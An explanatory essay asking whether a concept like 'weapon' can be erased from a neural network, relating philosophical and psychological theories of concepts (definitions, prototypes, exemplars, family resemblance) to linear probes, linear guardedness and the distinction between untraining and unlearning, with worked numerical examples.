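# Can a harmful concept be erased from a neural network if it has no defining attributes?

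## What a concept is, and where a neural network holds one

Concept erasure is any change to a trained neural network that aims to stop it representing or producing one concept while leaving the rest intact. Developers have tried it on sexual imagery, hazardous biology, toxic language and the contents of the Harry Potter books. They usually start with a word and some examples, and assume something about what the word refers to. Philosophers and psychologists were debating that assumption long before concept erasure existed. The four most relevant views are that a concept is a definition, a summary, a set of remembered examples, or a family of overlapping similarities. Each view implies a different test of whether a concept has been erased.

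Suppose a company asks an engineer to remove "weapon" from a model that draws pictures. Guns and hand grenades should go. A kitchen knife is harder, because it is a weapon in a picture of a mugging but cutlery when someone is chopping onions. Poison looks like any other liquid, and a screwdriver can kill someone but is almost never used that way. It is therefore unclear exactly what the engineer should remove.

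The answer would be fairly clear if "weapon" had defining attributes. A defining attribute is one that every instance of a concept must have and that helps determine what counts as an instance, as being unmarried does for bachelors. An engineer with a full set of these attributes could look for whatever in the network corresponds to each, but without them it is hard to say what to look for or when to stop.

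### Concepts as definitions

On the classical account, a concept is a definition, meaning a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) find versions of this view in antiquity and date the first serious challenges to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. The view is attractive because a single list of conditions explains how a person learns a concept (by assembling the conditions), how she sorts things (by checking them) and what the word refers to (whatever meets them).

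But hardly anyone can produce these definitions. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they still have not agreed on a replacement. Ordinary words are also hard to define. Laurence and Margolis retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attempt to define the verb "paint", taking the noun "paint" as given. To paint something might be to cover it with paint. But a paint factory that explodes covers the bystanders with paint without painting them, so the definition needs an agent. Someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes with paint has not painted them, so the agent must also intend the result. Even intention is not enough, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling.

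"Weapon" is also hard to define. "An object made to injure" excludes a kitchen knife used in a mugging. "Anything used to injure" includes staircases and cars, but excludes a missile that is never fired.

Defenders of definitions can reply that a long run of failures may only mean that definitions are hard to find. They can also reply that borderline cases are weak evidence against definitions by themselves, since a definition can be as vague as the thing it defines. Laurence and Margolis give the example of "black cat". Something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat, and a dark grey cat is a borderline case of both the definition and the concept.

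### Games

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it might be a mistake to search for a concept's defining attributes. In sections 65 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has never said what all language has in common. Wittgenstein admits this, denies that there is any such common feature, and uses the example of games to explain what he means.

Wittgenstein's advice on what games have in common is "don't think, but look!" Board games resemble one another in many ways, but card games lack some of those similarities and share others. Not all games involve competition, since patience has a single player. Nor do all involve winning and losing, since a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Skill at chess has little to do with skill at tennis, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but requires little of either. Games are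 connected by a network of overlapping and criss-crossing similarities, which Wittgenstein calls family resemblance. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* illustrates this with a family in which Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob the same ears, and Al and Bob the same smile, but no feature is common to all four. Wittgenstein also compares these similarities to the fibres of a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although none runs its whole length.

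A critic could reply that all games do share a property, that of having at least one feature on a long list. Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing with words. That seems too quick if the purpose is practical, because such a list is a good specification as long as someone can finish it. His better point, in section 68, is that the list has no fixed end, because people invent new games and go on using the old word for them.

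Wittgenstein allows that anyone can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose. Someone can define a pace as 75 centimetres, for example, though people usefully measured things in paces before it had an exact length. A customs authority's list of prohibited weapons is a boundary of this kind. In section 71 he adds that a concept with blurred edges is still a concept, and that an indistinct picture is sometimes exactly what a person needs.

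A note to these sections describes a situation close to the engineer's. Someone tells Wittgenstein to teach the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. The other person presumably need not have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Similarly, a company that asks for weapons to be removed from a model may never have thought about kitchen knives, but it can still properly complain when the model no longer draws a kitchen.

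### Twenty weapons, from gun to screwdriver

In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether everyday categories have the overlapping structure Wittgenstein described. "Weapon" was one of their six categories, along with furniture, vehicle, fruit, vegetable and clothing. They took twenty members of each, ranging from the best examples to the worst. The weapons began with gun, knife, sword and bomb, and ended with scissors, words, foot and screwdriver.

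Four hundred students each received six of the 120 items, one from every category, and had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Each item went to twenty students. Two judges then struck out attributes that were plainly false, and credited an item with an attribute from the category's list if it plainly applied and none of the twenty had happened to mention it. Every attribute received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

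$$F(i)=\sum_{a\in A(i)} n_a$$

Here $A(i)$ is the set of attributes of item $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of the category's twenty items that have attribute $a$. A gun scores high if its attributes are common among the other weapons. Rosch and Mervis compared these scores with typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. Rosch had already collected those judgements from other people on a seven-point scale.

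| Category | Rank correlation between score and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical members | Attributes common to the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The correlations are very high, and the highest is for weapon. They barely changed when Rosch and Mervis replaced the weights with their logarithms, so the result does not depend on one way of weighting.

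Four of the categories had exactly one attribute common to all twenty members, and two had none. In three of those four, the shared attribute was also true of many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" applies to every fruit, but also to bread. The last column of the table gives zero for five fruits even though people eat all of them, so that column presumably leaves out attributes that all twenty members share. Weapons could therefore have one universal attribute despite their zero, perhaps that they can hurt someone, though that is also true of stairs.

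People who hear about the result often object that the members of a category must have a great deal in common, even when they cannot name an attribute that every member has. Rosch and Mervis's explanation is that people who hear "weapon" think of guns and swords, which do have a great deal in common. An engineer who tests an edited model only on guns and swords could make the same mistake.

In a related study, fifteen people rated the similarity of every pair of weapons, and a scaling program placed the items in a space so that similar ones lay close together. The axes of the space were hard to interpret, but items with higher family-resemblance scores tended to lie closer to the centre (a rank correlation of 0.95). In a second experiment, another 400 students wrote down three categories for each item. The more typical a weapon was, the more "weapon" dominated its other labels (a correlation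 of 0.77). Poor examples of one category tend to belong to another. A screwdriver, for example, is primarily a tool, and "tool" is a neighbouring concept, meaning one that is similar to the target but should survive the target's removal.

Members of a specific category also tend to share more attributes than members of a general one. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of cars, trucks, chairs and lamps, they found that each of these categories had many more attributes common to all its members than "furniture" or "vehicle" did. Likewise, "gun" may well be closer to having a definition than "weapon" is.

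The method records only what students think is worth writing down in ninety seconds, so it would miss a shared attribute that was too obvious or too well hidden. As Laurence and Margolis point out, nobody lists "is an object" as an attribute of birds, most likely because it is too obvious to mention.

### What the members share, and what a mind stores

Weapons share features with one another, but few features are common to all of them. This could be true even if people do not recognise a weapon by comparing it with a summary in their heads. Discussions of "prototypes" often confuse the claim about weapons with the claim about recognition, and Rosch objected to this confusion in the reception of her own work. In *Principles of Categorization*, she writes that to speak of "the prototype" of an everyday category is a "convenient grammatical fiction". The experiments provide judgements of typicality,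 which could arise from several kinds of mental storage, including a set of remembered examples. The findings rule out some theories, such as any that predicts equal speed in recognising good and bad examples, but they do not show which of the remaining theories is correct.

The prototype account is one proposal about storage. It holds that membership depends on similarity to a summary of the category's characteristic attributes. None of the attributes is necessary, and a thing belongs if it matches enough of them, with some perhaps counting for more than others. Laurence and Margolis illustrate this with a measure of similarity from the psychologist Amos Tversky. If $I$ is the set of attributes in the summary and $J$ the set belonging to the thing in question, then

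$$\mathrm{Sim}(I,J)=a\,f(I\cap J)-b\,f(I-J)-c\,f(J-I)$$

Shared attributes raise the similarity, and attributes on only one side lower it. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each part counts, and $f$ can give individual attributes different weights. Suppose the summary for "bird" is that it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects, and every weight is one. A robin has all six attributes and scores 6. In their table, a chicken has only one of the six, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

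On this account, robins are more typical than chickens. If the mind adds up matches until the total passes a threshold, robins also reach it sooner, which fits the finding that people classify typical members faster and with fewer errors. But chickens score −4, so the threshold must be −4 or lower to include them. A python, which lays eggs but has none of the other attributes, also scores −4 and would count as a bird. The summary needs better attributes, such as feathers. Adding them seems like a step back towards a definition, though feathers aren't a defining attribute either, because a plucked chicken is still a bird.

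Plucked chickens illustrate a deeper difficulty. People do not think the summary settles what belongs to a concept. The summary for "grandmother" may include grey hair, glasses and baking cookies. But people know that a woman can have all of these attributes without being a grandmother, and that Tina Turner was a grandmother without fitting the summary. Laurence and Margolis therefore distinguish the attributes that people treat as evidence of membership from those they treat as making something a member. A trigger and a barrel are good evidence that something is a gun, but they do not make it one, since a convincing toy has both.

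### Remembered examples

On the exemplar account, people judge whether an item belongs to a category by its similarity to individual instances they remember, not to a summary of the category. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. A new item reminds a person of stored instances that resemble it. The evidence that it belongs to a category is its total similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its total similarity to everything stored.

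Similarity itself is a product. For each dimension on which two items can differ, such as colour or shape, a number between 0 and 1 measures how alike they are, with 1 for a perfect match. Multiply the numbers together and the result is the overall similarity. Medin and Schaffer describe their items as strings of four binary digits, one for each dimension. Suppose a person has learned that 1110 and 1010 belong to category A, and that 0001 and 1100 belong to category B. Now 1101 appears. Let every mismatch multiply the similarity by the same number $s$. The new item differs from the two A items on two and three dimensions, and from the two B items on two dimensions and one. The evidence for A is then

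$$\frac{s^2+s^3}{(s^2+s^3)+(s^2+s)}=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

With $s=0.2$, the probability of answering A is one in six. B is more likely mainly because one stored B item, 1100, is almost the same as the new one.

Under this rule, an item that closely resembles one stored member and hardly resembles another (total similarity $s+s^3$) scores higher than an item that moderately resembles two (total $2s^2$). The difference between the totals is $s(1-s)^2$, which is positive when $s$ lies between 0 and 1. A theory that only adds up matching attributes gives the two items the same score, because they have the same total number of mismatches.

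Multiplication also lets a single difference rule something out of a category, as failing a necessary condition would, without anyone having stored a definition. Medin and Schaffer illustrate this with shop mannequins. A mannequin resembles a human being in shape, size and clothing, but nobody mistakes it for one. If the number for being alive is close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, whatever the other numbers are. For a toy gun, the deciding number might be the one for whether it fires.

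The psychologist Robert Nosofsky generalised the rule from matching and mismatching attributes to distances in a space. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* sets out the step. Let $d_{ij}$ be the psychological distance between items $i$ and $j$, and let similarity fall off exponentially with it:

$$s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$$

If the distance is the sum of the differences along each dimension, its exponential is a product with one factor per dimension, which is Medin and Schaffer's rule. Items are now points, and a category is a set of remembered points, each with a zone of influence around it.

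The evidence on whether people store summaries or examples is mixed. In many experiments, volunteers learn categories of dot patterns, with each category made by randomly shifting the dots of one central pattern. They later classify the central pattern, which they have never seen, about as well as the patterns they trained on, which suggests that they extracted a summary. Medin and Schaffer answer that the central pattern resembles many of the stored ones, so memory for examples could produce the same advantage. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their example-based rule fitted the data better than rules that add up attributes. But *Exemplar theory's predicted typicality gradient can be tested and disconfirmed* reports that in an influential version of the dot-pattern task, typicality does not decline with distance from the central pattern in the way exemplar theory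 predicts, and that the data are consistent with prototype theories. People quite possibly do both, depending on the category and how many of its members they have seen.

### Odd numbers

All of this relies on typicality, and there is a strong objection to that. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's experiments using sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, along with four concepts that everybody can define: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure.

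In the first experiment, volunteers rated how good an example of its category each item was, and they gave graded ratings to the defined concepts too. For example, they rated 8 a better even number than 34. In the second, volunteers were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category, again for both kinds of concept. In the third, new volunteers first answered whether category membership was a matter of degree. They said it was not for defined concepts such as odd number, but they still gave those concepts graded ratings in the rating task that followed.

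Graded typicality does not show that a concept lacks a definition. A whole number is either odd or not, and raters agree on this, yet they still rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. Likewise, if people rate some weapons as more typical than others, the concept of a weapon may still have defining attributes.

It is less clear how much this damages the prototype account. Laurence and Margolis think a person may use a prototype for quick judgements about even numbers while believing that membership is all or nothing. Some psychologists have built theories on this idea, in which every concept has a fast identification procedure and a slower core that settles hard cases. But if the core is a definition, these theories still face the old problem of finding one.

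The objection also doesn't apply to evidence about membership itself. *Natural categories* describes an experiment in which thirty Princeton students decided whether items belonged to categories, while a separate group rated typicality. It concludes that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members. This is better evidence against sharp definitions than any typicality rating, but it is compatible with vague definitions. The case that "weapon" has no definition is therefore reasonable but some way short of proof. It rests mostly on the repeated failure to state a definition and on the near absence of shared attributes in people's lists.

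The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two other theories. In one, concepts work like terms in a scientific theory, which would explain why even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery to make it look like a raccoon. According to the other, atomism, a concept such as "dog" has no internal structure and is a concept of dogs because of its causal connection with dogs.

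### Inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring the error in its output, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After many rounds, the weights together encode a great deal about weapons, but no single weight holds the concept, so an engineer can't look up an entry for "weapon" and delete it.

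For each input, every layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers for each token, and larger models use thousands. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. A concept can therefore be present in a network both as a lasting capacity in the weights and as a temporary pattern in the activations when an input evokes it.

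A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so it makes sense to ask which activations lie near one another, much as Nosofsky did for items in the mind. Researchers have since measured typicality in language models as well. They also look for directions. A direction is a line through the space of activations along which some property of the input varies. One simple recipe takes several hundred sentences about weapons and several hundred similar sentences about other things, records the activation for each at some layer, averages the two groups, and subtracts one average from the other:

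$$v=\bar h_{\text{weapon}}-\bar h_{\text{other}}$$

The position of a new activation $h$ along the direction $v$ is the dot product $h\cdot v$, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The average $\bar h_{\text{weapon}}$ summarizes a category, so it is effectively a prototype. But because the researcher computed it, its existence doesn't show that the network uses such a summary.

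A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{weapon}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe on labelled examples changes only $w$ and $b$, while the network stays frozen. If the probe then does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about weapons in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may still not use that information, so researchers test this by altering the activation along the relevant direction and checking whether the output changes.

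A successful linear probe usually doesn't reveal which account of concepts is right. The probe weighs attributes, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold, which is how a simple prototype works. But the same arithmetic can express a definition. If "adult", "male" and "unmarried" each have a weight of one and the threshold is just below three, the sum picks out bachelors. So a probe can succeed whether the concept is a prototype or a definition. It is less suited to a concept made of remembered examples, because these can form several separate clusters, with guns in one place, poisons in another, and plumbing supplies and fruit juice in between. A linear probe draws one flat boundary through the space, so it generally cannot separate such clusters from what lies between them.

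Developers usually change a trained network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This takes far less computation than the original training. Fine-tuning can add an ability, such as answering politely, or suppress one, for instance by training a model to draw an empty hand where it used to draw a pistol. The weights that help to draw pistols also help to draw drills and hairdryers, so changing them to suppress one concept can also damage related ones.

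The engineer's picture generator would probably be a text-to-image diffusion model. Stable Diffusion is a well-known example. Such a model learns by repairing spoiled pictures. Training takes a picture with a caption, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has a network, the denoiser, predict the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. If $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption and $\epsilon$ the noise that went in, training makes the squared error as small as it can:

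$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction and $\theta$ stands for its weights.

To generate a new picture, the model reverses this process. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of activations, one for each token. The denoiser starts with pure noise, uses these activations to predict which part of it is noise, and removes a little. It repeats this a few dozen times until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a final network expands the result into pixels. At each denoising step, cross-attention layers let each region of the picture use information from the tokens most relevant to it, so the activation for "sword" mainly affects the region where the sword is forming.

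Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system pushes past the first, away from the second:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $g$, usually well above 1, sets the strength. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes at that step, so a developer can use it to target a single concept. If the prompt is just "gun", the term is the model's current estimate of what would make the picture more like a gun.

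A text-to-image model processes the word "gun" in its text encoder, but its ability to draw a gun lies mainly in the weights of its denoiser. If someone types "a bank robbery in Chicago, 1931", the model will quite likely draw a gun even though the prompt doesn't mention one, because so many of the robberies in its training pictures had guns.

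## What erasing a concept would mean on each account

An engineer who tries to erase "weapon" from a network may assume that someone can define the concept, that it sits in one place in the network, and that she can separate it from neighbouring concepts. Only the first assumption belongs to the classical account. A concept could satisfy any one of the three and fail the others.

"Odd number" has an exact definition, but a network that has learned arithmetic could easily spread the work of recognising odd numbers over many layers. Nobody can define Tina Turner's face, yet a picture model might store what it needs to draw her in a small group of weights, which could be removed without affecting its ability to draw other singers. The definition of "bachelor" makes the concept harder to separate, because spinsters are also unmarried and husbands are also men. An engineer who removes "unmarried"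 therefore damages "spinster" too. If she manages to remove only the combination and keep the separate attributes, anyone can reconstruct the concept by asking for an unmarried man.

A harmful concept's lack of defining attributes doesn't by itself show that nobody can erase it. That conclusion also requires assuming that erasure works by finding and removing defining attributes. A failed erasure is also poor evidence that a definition is missing, because the network may have spread the concept out or entangled it with neighbouring concepts.

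### Four tests

On the classical account, a concept is erased when the model can no longer represent its defining attribute. A model that cannot represent "unmarried" cannot apply the definition of a bachelor, but it might still recognise most bachelors from other evidence, such as their flats and their cooking. A model could therefore pass the classical test for erasure and still behave much as before.

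On the prototype account, a model whose concept of a weapon has been erased should no longer register how similar an item is to the summary. An engineer could test this by checking that the model's responses to Rosch and Mervis's twenty weapons, from gun to screwdriver, no longer vary with typicality. The test is weakest for poison, which bears little resemblance to the summary and which the model may recognise in some other way.

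On the exemplar account, erasing a concept means removing the influence of every instance of it. The natural comparison is with a network that was never trained on any of those instances, so the engineer needs to know what was in the training data as well as what the model does now.

If weapons are linked only by family resemblance, erasing the concept would mean removing every feature that links them. These features might include being sharp, exploding, and firing a projectile. But scalpels are sharp and fireworks explode, so taken literally, this test would destroy many neighbouring concepts too. A laxer test would let the features stay as long as the model cannot combine enough of them to represent a weapon. Someone would then have to say which combinations are enough, which is close to defining a weapon.

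These accounts describe how people hold concepts. A network might hold "weapon" in several of these ways at once, or in none, and an engineer rarely knows which. This matters because a removal that passes one test can fail another, as a small example shows.

### Five features

Suppose every item has five features, each present (1) or absent (0). The five members of the category have four features each: 01111, 10111, 11011, 11101 and 11110. The ten non-members have two each, such as 11000 or 00101. No feature is common to all the members or sufficient for membership, because each is missing from one member and occurs in four non-members. But any two members share three features.

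A simple prototype handles this category well. Let the summary be 11111, count the matches, and accept anything with three or more. To remove what this prototype relies on, take each item's average and subtract it from all five of its numbers:

$$x'=x-\bar{x}\,(1,1,1,1,1)$$

The member 01111 has an average of 0.8, and subtracting that from each feature gives (−0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The non-member 11000 has an average of 0.4 and becomes (0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). Each item's numbers now add up to zero. The subtraction removes the direction along which all five features increase together and leaves the other four dimensions unchanged.

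It has also made the averages of the two groups identical. Each position now contains 0.2 four times and −0.8 once among the members, and 0.6 four times and −0.4 six times among the non-members. Both sets of values average to zero. When two groups have the same mean, linear classifiers provably cannot achieve a lower average training loss than a constant guess, which here gives every item a one-in-three chance of being a member. This state is called linear guardedness. An ordinary linear probe trained on these items would not detect membership.

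But the groups are still easy to tell apart. Square the five numbers and add them up:

$$\text{members: } 4(0.2)^2+(0.8)^2=0.8\qquad \text{non-members: } 2(0.6)^2+3(0.4)^2=1.2$$

A classifier with a cut-off at 1 gets all fifteen items right. Networks can compute squares, at least approximately, because their layers are not purely linear. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the general point that methods of this kind may guarantee erasure only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers. Even the guarantee against linear classifiers is limited, because it concerns the average loss. A linear classifier with a cut-off at −0.6 on the first number still picks out 01111 and nothing else.

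The removal passes the prototype test if similarity is a count of matches, because every item now has the same total and similarity no longer separates members from non-members. It fails if similarity is closeness to the members' average, because that average is now zero and the members lie closer to zero than the non-members do.

Now suppose that the system stores all fifteen items and judges by Medin and Schaffer's rule, with each mismatch multiplying the similarity by 0.3. Averaging the similarities within each group keeps the ten non-members from dominating by sheer number. An item's membership score is then

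$$\frac{\text{average similarity to members}}{\text{average similarity to members}+\text{average similarity to non-members}}$$

The member 01111 has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy and 0.09 to each of the other four members, which differ from it in two places, so its average similarity to the members is 0.272. Six of the non-members differ from it in two places and four differ in four places, so its average similarity to them is 0.057. Its score is therefore about 0.83, while non-members score about 0.27.

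If someone deletes the stored copy of 01111, its average similarity to the remaining members is 0.09 and its score falls to 0.61. That is above half, so the system still classifies 01111 as a member. Deleting more members doesn't lower the score further while at least one remains, because each is exactly two mismatches away from 01111.

This result depends partly on the averaging. If the score uses totals instead, as in Medin and Schaffer's original rule, it falls from 0.70 to 0.39, and the deleted item does drop out of the category. The effect of one deletion therefore depends on how the system combines its memories, which an engineer usually doesn't know.

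The family-resemblance test is the hardest to pass. Deleting the first feature from every item leaves members with at least three of the remaining four features and non-members with at most two, so the groups are still perfectly separable. Deleting the second as well makes three members indistinguishable from three non-members. But some statistical difference between the groups remains until all five features are gone, and by then the ten non-members are also indistinguishable from one another.

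### Untraining and unlearning

Deleting the stored copy of 01111 succeeded if the aim was to remove that one item, because it left the system's memory exactly as it would have been without the item. Triantafillou and colleagues call this aim untraining and distinguish it from unlearning, which aims to remove the whole concept that the item represents.

Both definitions use the same ingredients. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $\mathcal{S}$ the forget set, which is the set of examples given to a removal method to show what should go. The method receives the trained model, the forget set and the data, and produces an edited model $M$. Let $T(X)$ be a model trained from scratch on the data $X$. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the definitions compare probabilities. Triantafillou and colleagues take the definition of untraining from earlier work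 on deleting personal data. Pick any set of possible models. Let $p$ be the probability that the retrained model $T(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})$ falls in that set, and $q$ the probability that $M$ does. Whichever set one picks, untraining requires that

$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad q\le e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, removal is exactly as likely to produce any given model as retraining without the forget set. Small positive values allow these probabilities to differ slightly.

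Unlearning changes what the result should match. Let $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ be the complete set of training examples that capture some behaviour or concept, and let the forget set contain only some representative ones. Unlearning succeeds if

$$M\;\text{ is indistinguishable from }\;T(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$$

The method is given a few examples but must produce a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on any of them. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure indistinguishability.

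They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the circles right, because it learned about circles from the other circles in the data. It gets the star wrong, because the data contain few other stars. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

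The effect of untraining therefore depends on how much the model relied on the particular examples. A standard measure is the memorisation score, which is the probability that the model gets an example right when trained on all the data, minus the probability when trained on everything except that example. If the membership scores in the five-feature example are probabilities, the memorisation score of 01111 is just over 0.2. Atypical examples tend to have higher scores, because a model cannot work them out from the rest. If the examples in a forget set have low memorisation scores and little influence on other examples, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model as it is.

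A model that has seen thousands of pictures of guns barely depends on any one of them, but it may have learned from a handful of pictures that a screwdriver can be a weapon. Untraining a sample of weapon pictures would therefore tend to remove the screwdriver first and leave the guns, which is a problem for anyone who wants to erase the whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted examples.

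Untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains every instance of the concept in the training data. On the exemplar account, erasing the concept means removing the influence of all these instances, which an engineer could also do by filtering them out before training.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction but name it the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of listed data and find other words for removing behaviours or knowledge. Their reason is that a request to remove listed data has a fixed standard of success, the model retrained without that data, while a request to "forget harmful behaviour" has none until someone decides where the boundary lies. For example, they must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions for making weapons or also the chemistry behind them. Similarly, "Forget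 Stephen King" could mean forgetting his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations. The unlearning definition of Triantafillou and colleagues doesn't avoid this problem, since someone has to make these choices before $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ exists.

### What a forget set leaves open

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a remark on their definition. In practice, people may be unable to specify the full set, and a forget set that contains only part of it does not determine which behaviour is meant.

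The five-feature category shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the forget set consists of 11110 and 11101. Both have the first three features, and no non-member has all three, so these features look like defining attributes even though the category has none. A removal method could therefore target anything with the first three features. It could remove that target perfectly and spare all ten non-members, yet leave 01111, 10111 and 11011 untouched.

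Pictures of guns and swords in the forget set could stand for weapons, metal objects, or things that appear in war films. Adding pictures of poison to that set, or pictures of saucepans to the examples the model should keep, rules out metal objects. Each addition excludes some readings, but a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule.

Wittgenstein discusses the same problem with colour samples in section 73 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he asks what shape a sample of green should be. If it is rectangular, someone might take it for a sample of a green rectangle, and if it is irregular, for a sample of irregularity. The way people use it makes it a sample of green. He makes a similar point about the word "game" in section 71. Someone explaining the word gives examples and intends them to be taken in a particular way. The learner is supposed to go on using the examples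 as other people do, not to find a common feature that the teacher failed to put into words.

People who learn a word have had years of practice with how others use examples, whereas a removal method generalises only according to its algorithm and what the network already represents. It may generalise as the developer intended, but the forget set cannot guarantee this. Triantafillou and colleagues include how large and how representative a forget set needs to be in their list of unexplored questions.

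Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, looked for this kind of failure in language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on twelve fantasy novels, one of them published after the model's original training. They then had the model unlearn that novel, with the other eleven as the material to keep, and measured what remained of the fan fiction based on it, using a test that estimates whether a sentence was in the training data. The further a fan-fiction sentence was from the novel's own sentences in the model's activations, the more likely the test was to count it as not forgotten.

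This is expected if forgetting spreads outwards from the listed examples and fades with distance. But the fine-tuning data apparently also included the fan fiction, so the model may have retained sentences that nobody had tried to remove. The result is therefore compatible with successful untraining.

The main experiment avoids that difficulty. Jia and colleagues automatically generated sentences that become more likely when a model trains on the forget set, but whose activations lie far from those of the forget set. They used three language models, three forget sets (the novel, toxic comments and text related to biological weapons) and two removal methods, which gave eighteen edited models. In 61.1% of the scenarios, a standard measure of forgetting differed noticeably between the forget set and the generated sentences, usually showing less forgetting for the generated sentences. The method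 searched for distant sentences, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary related text survives, but it shows that a good score on the forget set is weak evidence that the concept has gone.

### Is family resemblance just a long "or"?

A critic could object that this argument overstates the importance of missing definitions, because the five-feature category has a definition. Among the fifteen items, the members are those with at least three of the five features. There are ten possible sets of three features, so an item is a member if and only if it has features 1, 2 and 3, or features 1, 2 and 4, or any of the other eight sets.

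Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, argue that art has a definition of this form:

$$C\leftrightarrow (P\land Q\land R)\lor(Q\land R\land S\land T)\lor(Q\land W)\lor\dots$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". Each bracket is a minimally sufficient set of properties. Anything that has all of them is an instance of the concept, and if any one is dropped, the rest are not sufficient. The formula specifies exactly what makes something an instance, but it is not a classical definition, because no single list of conditions is both necessary and sufficient.

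Wittgenstein's complaint about playing with words concerns a weaker proposal, that the members share the property of having at least one feature on a list. That property is nearly useless here, since all ten non-members also have at least one of the five features. A list of sufficient combinations sorts all fifteen items correctly. It also excludes irrelevant features. Longworth and Scarantino cite the philosopher Aaron Meskin, who pointed out that an earlier version of the theory would let being made on a Thursday count towards something being art. A sufficient set that includes "made on a Thursday" is still sufficient without it, so the property cannot belong to a minimal set.

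An engineer with a list of the combinations of attributes that make something a weapon could test the model for each one and stop when it produced none of them, even though weapons have no common attribute.

New items are harder. Take 11100, which has three features. The rule "any three features" makes it a member. The rule "any four features" excludes it and classifies the original fifteen items just as well. The two measures from the worked example also disagree about it:

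| Item | Squared length after subtraction | Exemplar score |
|---|---|---|
| Members (four features) | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Non-members (two features) | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| New item with three features | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| New item with all five features | 0 | 0.92 |

The squared-length measure classifies the item with three features as a non-member, while the exemplar score narrowly classifies it as a member. Both measures classified every earlier case correctly, so we cannot use those cases to decide which is right about this one. *The Definition of Art* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) makes the same point about definitions that merely list cases, which "provide no clue to the next or general case".

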